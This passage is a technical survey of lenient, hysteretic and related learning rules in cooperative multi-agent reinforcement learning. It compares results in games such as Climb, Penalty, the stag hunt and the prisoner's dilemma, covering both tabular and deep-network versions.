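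LMRL2 can pass the two tests that no hysteretic learner passes because of its acceptance rule. On average, accepting low rewards with probability p has the same effect as a hysteretic step size of β = pα. Early on, p is below one seventh, and both agents in Climb can recognise a as the best action while their partners still choose at random. Later, p exceeds two thirds, and the agents value a gamble correctly. Whatever the value of θ, p takes about 390 uses of an action to rise from one seventh to two thirds. The method works if the partner has largely settled by then; otherwise, the agent again averages in its partner's mistakes.

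### Twelve games, 10,000 runs each

Wei and Luke compared LMRL2 with six other rules, always in self-play: distributed Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning, ordinary Q-learning, FMQ, WoLF-PHC and SOoN. WoLF-PHC is a win-or-learn-fast rule that works from estimated Q-values. SOoN ("swing between optimistic or neutral") keeps both a highest-reward estimate and an average for each action, and gives the highest more weight the more often it occurs. Suppose an action gives a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version of the rule, its value is halfway between the highest reward, 14, and the average, 7, which is 10.5. That is less than a reliable 11, so in partly random Climb the agent can still tell (a, a) from (b, b).

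They tuned every rule separately for every game, by hand and with an automatic search, and counted how many of 10,000 runs ended at a best joint action. The runs in the four repeated games lasted 15,000 rounds:

| Learning rule | Climb | Partly random Climb | Fully random Climb | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMRL2 | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 | 9,999 |
| SOoN | 10,000 | 9,995 | 8,723 | 10,000 |
| FMQ | 9,956 | 9,857 | 3,894 | 10,000 |
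| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 | 10,000 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 | 9,997 |
| WoLF-PHC | 387 | 391 | 676 | 9,951 |

With fixed rewards, a rule that never lowers its estimates is good enough, and distributed Q-learning is the simplest rule that solves Climb. When rewards are fully random, only LMRL2 and SOoN still succeed in most runs, and LMRL2 leads by a statistically significant margin. SOoN is significantly better in the partly random game. Both rules test whether a high reward is repeatable, LMRL2 by waiting and SOoN by counting how often the reward recurs.

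The other eight games have several states, and the agents' joint action affects which state comes next. In these games, the agent adds its estimate of future rewards to the immediate one. It also mixes a tenth of the next state's average temperature into that of the action it has just taken. Without this, the agents would stop being lenient in the first states of a game, which they visit most, before they had learned what the later states are worth. Wei and Luke also tried letting the mixing raise temperatures but never lower them, which seemed more sensible. In one game this cut the number of successful runs from 7,332 to 767, and they could not find out why.

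In that game, the two difficulties come from chance moves between states. The first state always pays nothing, but it can lead to a second state where the agents can earn 10. The probability of reaching the second state is 50 per cent if both agents choose a, 40 per cent if both choose c, 30 per cent for any other combination of b and c, and zero if only one agent chooses a. Against a random partner, a leads there 17 per cent of the time, b 20 per cent and c 23 per cent, so a looks worst on average. Optimism does not help either, because all three actions sometimes lead to the second state. LMRL2 found the best policy in 7,332 runs, and ordinary Q-learning, which has no optimism, found it in 5,337. Distributed and hysteretic Q-learning, which are too optimistic for this game, found it in only 2,272 and 2,737.

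LMRL2 was not the best rule in every test. In games with several states, Wei and Luke counted a run as correct if the agents played optimally from the start of the game, and as complete if they had also learned the best joint action in states that optimal play might never reach. In a game that tempts agents with small immediate rewards away from a path that ends in a reward of 30, LMRL2 was correct in all 10,000 runs but complete in only 8,407, against 9,999 for distributed Q-learning. In a version of this game with random rewards, LMRL2 was complete in 548 runs, against 5,147 for WoLF-PHC, but correct in 9,997, against 5,897 for WoLF-PHC. Over all twelve games, LMRL2 was in the statistically best group eleven times for correctness and eight for completeness, more often than any other rule.

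Two features of the design favour LMRL2. First, Wei and Luke ran every rule for as long as the slowest one needed, and LMRL2 is slow because it must wait for its temperatures to fall. The counts therefore measure the quality of the final policy, not the reward lost during learning. Second, LMRL2 was tuned for nine of the twelve games. Only one parameter changed each time, but θ ranged from 1 to ten million. A designer can choose such a value only by trying several and checking which leads to the best joint action, so the designer must already know that action. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of the experiments in their 2012 survey because they found them too hard to tune. That complaint seems too strong for the 2006 learner, which solved all four repeated games with a single setting, though all four have rewards of similar size.

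### How a lenient pair still fails

A lenient learner compares each reward with its current estimate, so an initial Q-value that is too high blocks learning. If all Q-values in Climb start at 15, every reward is below the agent's estimates, and it ignores nearly all of them. Its Q-values stay equal, so it picks actions at random, and the temperatures of all three actions fall together. By the time it stops ignoring low rewards, the agent has learned nothing from its lenient phase and continues as an ordinary learner. Wei and Luke found that success in Climb dropped quickly once the initial value rose above 10.

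To fix this, they suggest starting each Q-value at either the lowest reward the game can give, which the designer must know, or the first reward the action brings, which fails if that reward was a lucky one. Lenient FAQ-learning avoids the problem because it takes the best of κ rewards without comparing them with the current Q-value, so the influence of the initial value fades.

The other failure occurs after two agents have found the best joint action, when one of them explores and the resulting penalty drives its partner away. Wei and Luke call this optimal policy destruction. In fully random Climb, suppose an agent correctly values a at 11 and its partner tries b. If the reward is −65 and the agent does not ignore it, one update with a step size of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 3.4. Action c can then look better, and an agent that has stopped playing a cannot find out that its estimate is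 now too low. In one of their runs with softmax choice throughout, both agents rated a highest after about 2,000 rounds but had switched to c by round 2,500.

This is why LMRL2 stops exploring abruptly when the average temperature falls below 2. Wei and Luke added the cut-off to prevent numerical overflow and found that it also protected good policies. When they varied it, the share of runs that lost the best policy and the share that ended at a wrong one rose and fell together. The cut-off works less well if one agent reaches it before the other, since the agent still exploring can keep causing penalties. It can also come before the agents have discovered action a, though they sometimes recover. An agent that has stopped exploring updates only the Q-value of the action it plays, so if that value falls far enough, a has the highest Q-value and the agent plays it again.

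In one game with rewards between 0 and 1, softmax choice at LMRL2's usual temperatures was almost random, so Wei and Luke had to divide the exploration temperature by ten. They tried to make the choice independent of reward scale by ranking the actions and applying softmax to the ranks. This helped in some games, including fully random Climb, where successes rose from 9,016 to 9,217, but did badly in others. In the game with random transitions between states, successes fell from 7,332 to 1,739.

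### How close the algorithms are to the theory

The fixed-κ theory describes lenient FAQ-learning accurately, as the stag hunt plots show, but describes LMRL2 only roughly at each moment. In the stag hunt, an agent that accepts low rewards with probability p prefers stag once its partner hunts stag with probability above 2p/(1 + 2p). At p = 1/3 this threshold is 0.40, close to the 0.42 for κ = 2. With θ = 1, LMRL2 starts at a threshold of about 0.04, which corresponds to κ = 28, and moves to the ordinary 2/3 as its temperatures fall. Stag's basin of attraction shrinks during learning, so the outcome depends on whether the pair crosses the final boundary in time. Agents with the same starting policies can reach different outcomes if their temperatures or Q-values differ, which a plot of policies alone doesn't show.

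The algorithms do better than the theory suggests at choosing between equally good actions. In the theory, two softmax learners with a fixed κ of 25 can stay undecided forever. Wei and Luke tested LMRL2 in Penalty with values of θ from 1 to 100,000, and it found a best joint action in all 1,000 runs at each value. In a sample run with θ = 10,000,000, both agents valued a and c at nearly 10 for about 6,500 rounds. One then switched firmly to a, and the other followed about 250 rounds later. Leniency had faded enough for a small difference between the two estimates to grow.

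The convergence theorem for lenient learners assumes infinite populations, fixed rewards and a constant number of partners per candidate. None of these holds for LMRL2, so the theorem does not apply to it. According to Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it is an open question which assumptions make independent Q-learners converge, and what they converge to. Other methods for independent learners do have guarantees. For example, *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* proves that one such algorithm converges to the best joint policy in games with random transitions and common interests.

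The tabular rules have changed little since 2016. The September 2026 version of Amato's chapter on improving independent Q-learning presents distributed, hysteretic and lenient Q-learning, and uses Wei and Luke's rule for the lenient one. Climb is also still used as a test. *QSIM* (2026), a method meant to keep agents from overestimating the value of their actions, uses its fixed-reward version, which distributed Q-learning solved in all 10,000 of Wei and Luke's runs.

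Amato considers lenient learners potentially better than hysteretic ones because they adjust their optimism separately for each action in each situation. However, this requires a second table as large as the first. If agents see only part of their surroundings and must remember what they have observed, both tables need an entry for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

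## Does leniency work with neural networks?

Lenient Q-learning keeps tables of Q-values and leniency temperatures, with an entry for every action in every state. An agent that sees its surroundings as an image may never see the same image twice, so it cannot fill these tables. A deep Q-network instead takes the image as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Each update changes the network's weights, so learning about one state also shifts the estimates for others.

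A deep Q-network agent stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. When two agents learn together, many of these experiences were recorded with a partner that has since changed its policy, which makes the moving target problem worse. The two agents also draw different samples, so they learn from different rounds. Amato recounts that some early methods switched the memory off. In 2017 Omidshafiei and colleagues instead had the agents number their experiences by episode and step and draw the same numbers, so that both trained on the same moments. They combined this with hysteretic updates.

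### Lenient deep Q-learning

*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Tuyls, Bloembergen and Savani, 2018) presents a way to attach temperatures to images. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, turns each image into a list of 512 numbers. The agent multiplies this list by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the 64 results. It then looks up a temperature by the signs and the action. Similar images tend to give the same signs, and so to share temperatures. Every temperature T starts at 1.

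After each action the agent calculates its leniency,

l = 1 − exp(−KT)

and stores it in the replay memory with the experience. When it later samples that experience, it compares the reward, plus the estimated value of the next state, with its current estimate. It always trains on a higher result, and it drops a lower one with probability l. With K = 2 it starts by dropping 86 per cent of low results, and with K = 3 it drops 95 per cent.

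The agent stores l at the time of the event, so a low reward from the first episodes, when the agents play poorly, keeps its high leniency however late the agent samples it. This suits a replay memory, where many experiences involve partners that have since changed their behaviour. Palmer and Bloembergen had first used leniency to decide which experiences to store. That worked badly, presumably because the agents had stored everything during their initial random phase.

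LMRL2's temperature mixing, which keeps agents lenient in the first states of a game, did not slow the cooling enough in the deep version. Palmer and Bloembergen's agents instead wait until the episode ends and then work backwards, multiplying the temperature of the action taken n steps before the end by

exp(−0.01 × 0.95ⁿ)

The last action's temperature falls by 1 per cent, and the temperature of an action 50 steps earlier falls by less than 0.1 per cent. The agents therefore learn accurate averages near the reward while they are still optimistic about the steps that lead to it. A ceiling on all temperatures, which falls by 0.1 per cent per episode, ensures that leniency eventually ends. After a failed episode, the agent applies only the ceiling, because untrained agents can spend thousands of steps trying to get through one doorway together, and cooling at every attempt would use up their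 leniency there.

The temperatures also control exploration. The agent picks a random action with probability T̄^ξ, where T̄ is the average temperature in the current state and ξ is a constant. At T̄ = 0.1 it explores 10 per cent of the time if ξ = 1 and 56 per cent if ξ = 0.25.

### Carrying an object together

In the test task, two agents in a grid world leave a room, grasp an object from either side and carry it to a drop zone. The object moves only if both choose the same direction, which happens 20 per cent of the time when they choose at random. The agents receive a reward only on delivery. Ordinary deep Q-networks failed to coordinate in many runs.

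Palmer and Bloembergen compared lenient with hysteretic networks over 30 runs of 5,000 episodes each, first with fixed rewards. The table shows the average steps per episode at the end of training and the total steps per run in millions. Lower is better for both. β is the learning rate for low results as a fraction of the rate for high ones.

| Learning rule | Open layout: final steps | Open layout: total | Narrow passages: final steps | Narrow passages: total |
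|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteretic, β = 0.5 | 36.4 | 1.09 | 45.3 | 1.59 |
| Hysteretic, β = 0.6 | 36.1 | 1.15 | 704.9 | 4.74 |
| Lenient, with LMRL2's temperature mixing | 36.9 | 1.41 | 376.2 | 3.95 |
| Lenient, cooling backwards from the end | 36.8 | 1.36 | 45.7 | 2.10 |

With fixed rewards, a well-chosen hysteretic network performs as well as a lenient one and trains faster, much as in the tabular experiments.

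The second test had two drop zones. One always gave a reward of 0.8, and the other gave 1 with 60 per cent probability and 0.4 otherwise, for an average of 0.76. Each rule had 40 runs.

| Learning rule | Runs that ended at the better zone |
|---|---|
| Hysteretic, β = 0.7 | 42.5% |
| Hysteretic, β rising to 0.9 near the end of the episode | 77.5% |
| Lenient, ε-greedy exploration | 75% |
| Lenient, exploration by temperature, best setting | 97.5% |
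| The same, with a more slowly falling ceiling | 100% |

A short calculation shows why a constant β fails. A hysteretic learner's value for the random zone settles where its upward and downward moves cancel, at (0.6 + 0.16β) / (0.6 + 0.4β). This is below 0.8 only if β is above 0.75. At β = 0.7 the value is 0.81, which is slightly too high. But in the first test, agents with β = 0.8 already struggled to carry the object at all and still needed 529 steps per episode at the end of training. A β that rises during the episode can meet both needs, because the agents need optimism in the early steps and accuracy at the drop zone. Lenient agents get both from their temperatures. With K = 3, they value the random zone correctly once the temperature there is below about 0.1.

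The 97.5 and 100 per cent results come from a search over 27 combinations of three settings, and the 100 per cent result also needed one further change. The worst combinations did much less well. The slower ceiling also added about 1.7 million steps per run. When Palmer and Bloembergen added noise to the images, agents that looked up temperatures by the exact image went to the wrong zone, while agents with the autoencoder still chose the right one in 97.5 per cent of runs. In preliminary trials with a popular variant of the replay memory that samples some experiences more often than others, lenient agents consistently settled on the wrong zone.

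*Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) reports a less favourable independent test, which used the same task, rewards and published settings but ran for only 1,000 episodes. Lenient networks delivered to the better zone in 33 per cent of all episodes, compared with 21 per cent for ordinary networks and 10 per cent for hysteretic networks with a rising β. The paper's own model, which is based on human memory, reached 80 per cent. These figures include the early episodes, and after 1,000 episodes the ceiling is still 0.37, so a lenient agent could still be ignoring up to half of its low results.

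Slow learning does not obviously explain the results of another of their tests, in which the better zone paid 32 with probability 10 per cent and nothing otherwise, while the other always paid 3. Lenient and hysteretic networks chose the better zone in only 2 per cent of episodes, although optimistic agents should overestimate its value. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the general decline in this setting to the frequent zero rewards.

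### Too lenient or not lenient enough

The next test was harder and came partly from the same researchers. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019; preprint 2018) turned the Climb game into a task for two firefighters. Each picks up an explosive device, a fire extinguisher or a fire blanket (actions a, b and c), and then both walk to a fire. Two devices give a reward of 0.8, two extinguishers 0.6, and a device with an extinguisher −1. In a partly random version, two extinguishers give a reward of 1 with 60 per cent probability and 0 otherwise. The researchers estimate that the game has about 16 million combinations of state and action.

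In one layout the agents could see each other choose, so one could wait and match the other's choice. Lenient networks generally moved towards the best outcome there, even with random rewards. In the other layout the agents chose in separate rooms, as in the original Climb game. Lenient networks coped with partly random rewards but struggled when every reward was random, and they had little success once ten civilians wandered around and blocked paths. Hysteretic networks with β = 0.9 drifted to the blanket even with fixed rewards. With β = 0.5 they solved the fixed version but shifted towards the extinguisher in the partly random one.

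Palmer and colleagues describe a dilemma for the lenient agents. While the temperatures are high, the agents are misled by the reward of 1 for two extinguishers. If the temperatures fall quickly, the agents start counting the −1 from mismatches and fall back into relative overgeneralization. The civilians made this worse by making the Q-values swing, which led to long periods of mismatched choices. Palmer and colleagues chose slow cooling, and after 10,000 episodes the agents had still not settled. In a simplified version, agents learned faster when fewer cells gave access to the fire, because there were fewer temperatures to cool.

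Their alternative, negative update intervals, replaces cooling with a range of total rewards that the agent treats as normal for each piece of equipment. The top of the range is the highest reward so far. The bottom starts at the same value and falls slightly, but only after an episode with a reward close to the highest. The agent stores an episode in its memory only if the reward is at least the bottom of the range and no more than one standard deviation below the recent average for that equipment. Mismatches with a reward of −1 therefore never reach the network, however long training lasts. Each piece of equipment also has its own memory of 100 episodes, so the agent does not forget a choice it has not made for a while.

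This rule led to the best outcome in most runs in both layouts, and the agents recovered when the civilians disturbed the Q-values. However, someone must tell the agent which episodes count as the same choice, which is easy for equipment but not for most tasks. The rule also assumes that the worst reward from successful coordination is higher than the punishment for a mismatch. The fully random version breaks this assumption, because the reward is sometimes 0 for two extinguishers and sometimes 0.2 for a device with an extinguisher. A couple of runs failed in that version.

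### Is leniency still in use?

Leniency is still taught, but it has not become a standard part of deep multi-agent learning. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) lists lenient Q-learning among its methods, with traffic signal control as an application. Amato's textbook covers the lenient deep Q-network but notes that nobody extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Amato suggests that grouping whole histories instead of single images should work.

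The hysteretic rule adds only one parameter to ordinary Q-learning and seems to have lasted better. *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) uses a hysteretic network with memory as a baseline for agents that train separately. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (November 2026) still lists hysteretic learning rates as a building block.

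According to Amato, the most common approach is now centralised training for decentralised execution, in which agents share information during training, such as the full state or each other's policies, but afterwards act only on their own observations. Sharing information does not remove relative overgeneralization by itself. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested MAPPO, a widely used method that takes this approach, on Climb with 25 rounds per episode. MAPPO earned 175, or 7 a round, the payoff of the worse equilibrium. In Penalty with k = −25 or lower, it earned 2 a round, the payoff of the safe equilibrium. Two methods designed for better exploration got the same results.

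MAPPO fails because its shared value estimate describes how good the situation is, while each agent still judges its own action by what happened when its partner was exploring. The agent makes an action more likely if the result was better than the estimate and less likely if it was worse. The difference between the result and the estimate is called the advantage. Zhao and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero, so that the agent never directly lowers an action's probability. With this change, MAPPO earned 11 a round in Climb and 10 in Penalty, the highest possible payoffs. Across 19 tasks, including simulated robots and a cooperative cooking game, the changed method beat strong competitors on 13 and matched them on the rest. It sometimes learned more slowly at first because it ignores part of its data.

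Optimism suits methods like MAPPO better than it suits Q-learning. A Q-network's training target uses the highest estimate for the next state, which tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy, and an optimistic rule is slow to correct the error. In the cooking game, Zhao and colleagues found that the most optimistic hysteretic networks had the highest Q-values and the worst performance. MAPPO avoids this source of error because it estimates values from what the current policies earn, without taking a maximum. But the optimistic version of MAPPO can still be misled by random rewards, like other optimistic learners. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gradually reducing the optimism, as lenient learning does, is a possible remedy, which they leave to future work.

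Several other remedies also rely on some form of optimism or on better models of the partner:

- Likelihood Q-learning, from 2020, estimates the whole range of returns an action can bring and takes smaller steps for unlikely results, which may come from a partner's exploration. Amato reports that adding it to a hysteretic network outperformed forms of lenient Q-learning.
- *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has each agent learn a range of states that could come next and update towards the best of them.
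- Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, prove that agents avoid relative overgeneralization if each one's model of the others matches their optimal policies in training and their actual actions afterwards. Their agents reach this match by negotiating over their choices, so they need a channel between them. Sheng and colleagues consider lenient learning impractical because it has too many settings to tune.

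*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to the theory of lenient payoffs. It replaces an action's average reward with

(1/b) ln Σⱼ yⱼ exp(b aⱼ)

where aⱼ is the reward against partner action j, yⱼ is that action's probability and b sets the degree of optimism. Near b = 0 this is the ordinary average, and for large b it approaches the highest reward, so b plays the part of the degree of leniency κ. In the stag hunt with b = 1, stag looks better than hare once the partner hunts stag more than 34 per cent of the time, which lies between the thresholds for κ = 2 and κ = 3. The formula also overrates gambles. A reward of 6 or 0 with equal probability looks worth 5.3 instead of 3. In a task where two agents balance a ball on a table, the method scored 169.2 against 167.9 for hysteretic Q-learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning, a small gain given a spread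 of about 2 between runs.

### No map of basins for networks

None of this work extends the basin-of-attraction analysis to neural networks. Even for tabular learners, a plot of policies leaves out the Q-values and temperatures. For a neural network, it would also leave out the weights and replay memory, which affect the next update. Current theory of Q-learning dynamics still concerns games with payoff tables. The "random networks" in *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025), for example, are graphs of which agents play each other.

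Existing guarantees don't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Amato notes that policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, converge to a local optimum under mild conditions even when agents train separately. In Climb, both (a, a) and (b, b) are local optima. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for policies stored as tables, a deterministic policy is a resting point of its method exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, so both (a, a) and (b, b) are resting points.

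Experiments could estimate the basins by starting networks from many different policies. Palmer and colleagues came closest to this with triangular plots of how often their firefighters chose each piece of equipment during training. Each path averages 30 runs and has a single averaged starting point, so the plots show where typical agents went but not where the boundary between basins lies.

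## Does leniency help when interests conflict or the partner is not lenient?

Research on lenient learning uses "cooperation" in a narrow sense. Wei and Luke call a game cooperative if all agents receive the same reward. No agent in such a game has to give anything up for its partner, so the only difficulty is finding the best joint action. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 or 2 points, depending on what the partner does, and raises the partner's by 3 or 4. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term social dilemma for games in which each agent has a short-term incentive to act selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Panait and colleagues developed leniency for games with a shared reward. The stag hunt lies in between, because its agents can earn different rewards but both prefer the same outcome.

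### Lenient learners still defect

Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability y. The best of κ rewards for an action is the lower one only if the partner defected all κ times, which happens with probability (1 − y)^κ. To a lenient agent, cooperating is therefore worth 3 − 3(1 − y)^κ and defecting 5 − 4(1 − y)^κ. Defecting is ahead by

2 − (1 − y)^κ

Defecting looks better than cooperating by 1 + y to an ordinary learner, where y is the probability that the partner cooperates, and by at least 1 to any learner. This gap grows with the degree of leniency κ, so leniency makes defecting look slightly better. If the partner cooperates half the time, the gap is 1.5 for κ = 1 and 1.97 for κ = 5.

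Leniency helps only if an action's low rewards hide a high one. Defecting earns more than cooperating whichever choice the partner makes, so the best reward from defecting over any κ partner choices beats the best reward from cooperating. The same argument applies to any action that is better whatever the partner does. Learners with fading leniency, such as LMRL2, do no better. If they accept low rewards with probability p, defecting leads cooperating by 1 + y/(y + p(1 − y)), which is again between 1 and 2.

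In the prisoner's dilemma, exploration makes agents sometimes cooperate by mistake, and leniency reduces this cooperation. At τ = 1, leniency with κ = 5 lowers the rate of cooperation between two FAQ-learners from 23 to 17 per cent and each agent's reward from 1.63 to 1.48. The diagrams in the 2015 survey by Bloembergen and colleagues are consistent with this calculation. They show that pairs of lenient FAQ-learners and mixed pairs both converge much as ordinary pairs do.

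### Trying each action a few times and copying the winner

A different learning rule does sustain some cooperation in this game without memory. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) studies a large population whose members occasionally reconsider their action. When reconsidering, an agent tries each action k times, each time against a new random partner, and adopts the one with the higher total reward.

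With one trial per action, cooperation dies out. Cooperating does better only if the agent meets a cooperator when it cooperates and a defector when it defects, which gives payoffs of 3 and 1. If p is the share of cooperators, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is less than p, so the share falls. With two trials per action, an agent has two chances to meet a cooperator while cooperating. When cooperators are rare, one such meeting is enough, because 3 + 0 beats 1 + 1. A fraction of about 2p of the agents that reconsider therefore choose to cooperate, and cooperation spreads until agents often meet cooperators in their defecting trials too.

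Arigapudi and colleagues state the general condition using rewards rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Let l be the loss from cooperating with a defector and g the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. For k ≥ 2, universal defection is stable if l is above 1/(k − 1) and unstable if l is below it. If both g and l are below 1/(k − 1), the population settles at between 28 and 50 per cent cooperation from any mixed start. In the game used here, g is 1 and l is ½, so universal defection is unstable at k = 2 and stable from k = 4. At k = 3, the totals that decide stability are equal, since 3 + 0 + 0 = 1 + 1 + 1.

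An agent could also compare the highest single reward from each set of trials, as a lenient learner might. The table gives the share of cooperators at which the population settles under each rule, with ties broken by a coin toss.

| Trials per action | Comparing totals | Comparing highest rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% |
| 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 15% |

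An agent that cooperates with a defector scores one point less than if it had defected. In a total, these losses add up until a single success can no longer offset them. The maximum excludes them, so one success is enough however many failures there are.

Comparing maxima preserves cooperation among sampling agents, but lenient learners always defect because they make many more comparisons. A sampling agent compares two small sets of trials once and adopts the action with the higher maximum, even if that result was luck. A lenient Q-learner with small steps in effect averages over many such sets, which cancels the luck and leaves only the average gap, and that gap always favours defecting. Cooperation in the sampling model depends on agents misjudging their own interests. At 26 per cent cooperation, any one of them would gain about 1.26 a round by defecting, yet together they earn 1.7 each,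 compared with 1 if everyone defected.

The difference between totals and maxima also matters in coordination games, where more trials can stabilize a poor equilibrium if agents compare total rewards but not if they compare maximum rewards. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both choose the first action, 2 if both choose the second and nothing otherwise. Under Arigapudi and colleagues' condition, the worse equilibrium is unstable for two to four trials per action and stable from six, because six rewards of 2 add up to more than one reward of 10. With maxima, one reward of 10 is enough to favor the first action, however many trials there are.

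Arigapudi and colleagues think people in experiments are likely to try each action only two or three times. Across 29 laboratory sessions of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, subjects cooperated 37 per cent of the time on average. They cooperated less often when l was larger, while g made no difference. This roughly fits the model, although players who make more mistakes when little is at stake could also average 37 per cent.

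Sample size also matters in the hawk–dove game, in which aggression is the better choice only if the other side yields. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) shows that when the stakes are large, a state in which both sides mix the two actions is stable if agents try each action fewer than 20 times and unstable if they try each 20 or more times.

### When each agent prefers a different outcome

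In 2011, Bloembergen and colleagues paired a lenient FAQ-learner with an ordinary one in the battle of the sexes, where the row agent prefers opera and the column agent prefers football. The lenient learner's preferred event had the larger basin of attraction.

A lenient row agent values opera at 2 − 2(1 − y)^κ and football at 1 − y^κ, where y is the probability that its partner chooses opera. It prefers opera when y is above a threshold, which falls from 33 per cent for an ordinary learner to 27 per cent at κ = 2 and 13 per cent at κ = 5, because leniency makes the agent overrate opera, its favourite event, more than football. Under the replicator equation, two ordinary learners end up at the opera from half of all starting points. If only the row agent is lenient, the share rises to 55 per cent at κ = 2 and 67 per cent at κ = 5. The ordinary learner therefore gives way more often, and receives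 1 instead of 2 when it does.

The advantage disappears if the partner is equally lenient, and both agents then hold out more often for their own favourite. Two agents that start at (½, ½) move towards the mixed equilibrium until chance tips them to one side. For ordinary learners, each agent's average payoff at that equilibrium is 0.67 a round. With κ = 5, each agent chooses its own favourite 87 per cent of the time at the equilibrium, so they rarely coordinate and get only 0.34.

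Leniency can also hurt an agent whose partner has opposing interests. In the version of matching pennies where the row agent earns 3 if both coins show heads, the column agent plays heads a quarter of the time at the Nash equilibrium, and the row agent earns 0.75. A row agent with κ = 2 overrates heads, so it keeps moving towards heads until the column agent plays heads only 18 per cent of the time. Lenient softmax learners with a low exploration temperature settle near this point, where the row agent earns about 0.68.

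Learners can also gain by responding less to rewards without being lenient. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) studies pairs of learners that differ in how strongly they react to payoff differences. In each step, one agent compares its reward with what its other action would have earned. It then switches with a probability that depends on the difference and on a sensitivity β. When β = 0, switching is a coin toss. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent with β = 5 defected more often than its partner with β = 2 and earned more.

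The result was the opposite in a snowdrift game, where each agent prefers to defect if the other cooperates but would rather cooperate than have both defect. The noisy agent, with β = 2, earned more than the sensitive one, with β = 16. When only the noisy agent cooperates, it earns just 0.1 and loses little by defecting, so it switches 45 per cent of the time it gets the chance. Its sensitive partner then switches to cooperating. When only the noisy agent defects, it earns 1.5 and would lose 0.5 by switching, so it switches only about 27 per cent of the time. Couto and colleagues also let β evolve. β often kept rising in prisoner's dilemmas but stopped at a finite value in many snowdrift games. This noise blurs both high and low rewards, whereas leniency discards only low ones, but both can lead to the outcome an agent prefers.

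### A lenient learner with an ordinary partner

In the stag hunt, the agents want the same outcome, so a lenient learner's persistence can help its partner. The 2015 survey by Bloembergen and colleagues reports that an ordinary FAQ-learner paired with a lenient one is drawn towards stag. The strength of this effect depends on how fast each agent learns, and the lenient agent learns more slowly because it collects κ rewards per update. The 2011 experiments compensated for this difference in speed. The table shows the effect under the replicator equation with κ = 5 for lenient agents.

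| Pair | Share of starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | 26% |
| One lenient, one ordinary, equal speed | 61% |
| One lenient, one ordinary, lenient agent five times slower | 47% |
| Two lenient learners | 86% |

The lenient learner must raise its probability of hunting stag above two thirds, the threshold at which the ordinary learner starts to favor stag, before the ordinary learner has stopped hunting stag. Starting from (½, ½), the pair that learns at equal speeds reaches the stag equilibrium, but the pair with the slow lenient agent narrowly misses it.

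In games with heavy penalties, one lenient agent is rarely enough for a pair to reach the best joint action. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2004) reported that a learner using FMQ, which favours actions that often bring their highest reward, could lead an ordinary learner to that joint action. In *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?*, Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005) tested whether this holds more widely by pairing FMQ, ordinary Q-learning and the original lenient learner in the Climb and Penalty games, with 30 sets of 1,000 runs per pair. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at a best joint action.

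| Pair | Climb | Penalty | Partly random Climb | Fully random Climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary + ordinary | 46 | 100 | 47 | 46 |
| Lenient + lenient | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| FMQ + FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Lenient + ordinary | 47 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| FMQ + ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.3 |
| FMQ + lenient | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.4 |

FMQ helps an ordinary learner succeed in the first three games. But in fully random Climb, every mixed pair in the table does far worse than two ordinary learners. The lenient learner doesn't help an ordinary partner in Climb and makes results much worse in both random versions. In a sample run of the partly random game, the ordinary learner included the early penalties in its averages and soon preferred c. The lenient learner still had optimistic estimates for a and b, but it could not get their high rewards alone and eventually settled on c too.

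Sullivan and colleagues also tested a lenient evolutionary algorithm, which at first scored each action by the best of five rewards and gradually included the others. Paired with an ordinary learner, it found the best joint action in 91 per cent of runs in Climb but 23 per cent in the fully random version of the game. They recommend giving all agents the same learning rule when the designer can choose.

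Wei and Luke repeated the exercise with LMRL2 and found a similar pattern. The figures are successful runs out of 10,000.

| LMRL2 paired with | Climb | Partly random Climb | Fully random Climb | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMRL2 | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 | 9,999 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 27 | 3 | 7 | 8,475 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 7 | 6 | 24 | 8,514 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 9,933 | 56 | 2 | 10,000 |
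| SOoN | 31 | 26 | 25 | 9,999 |

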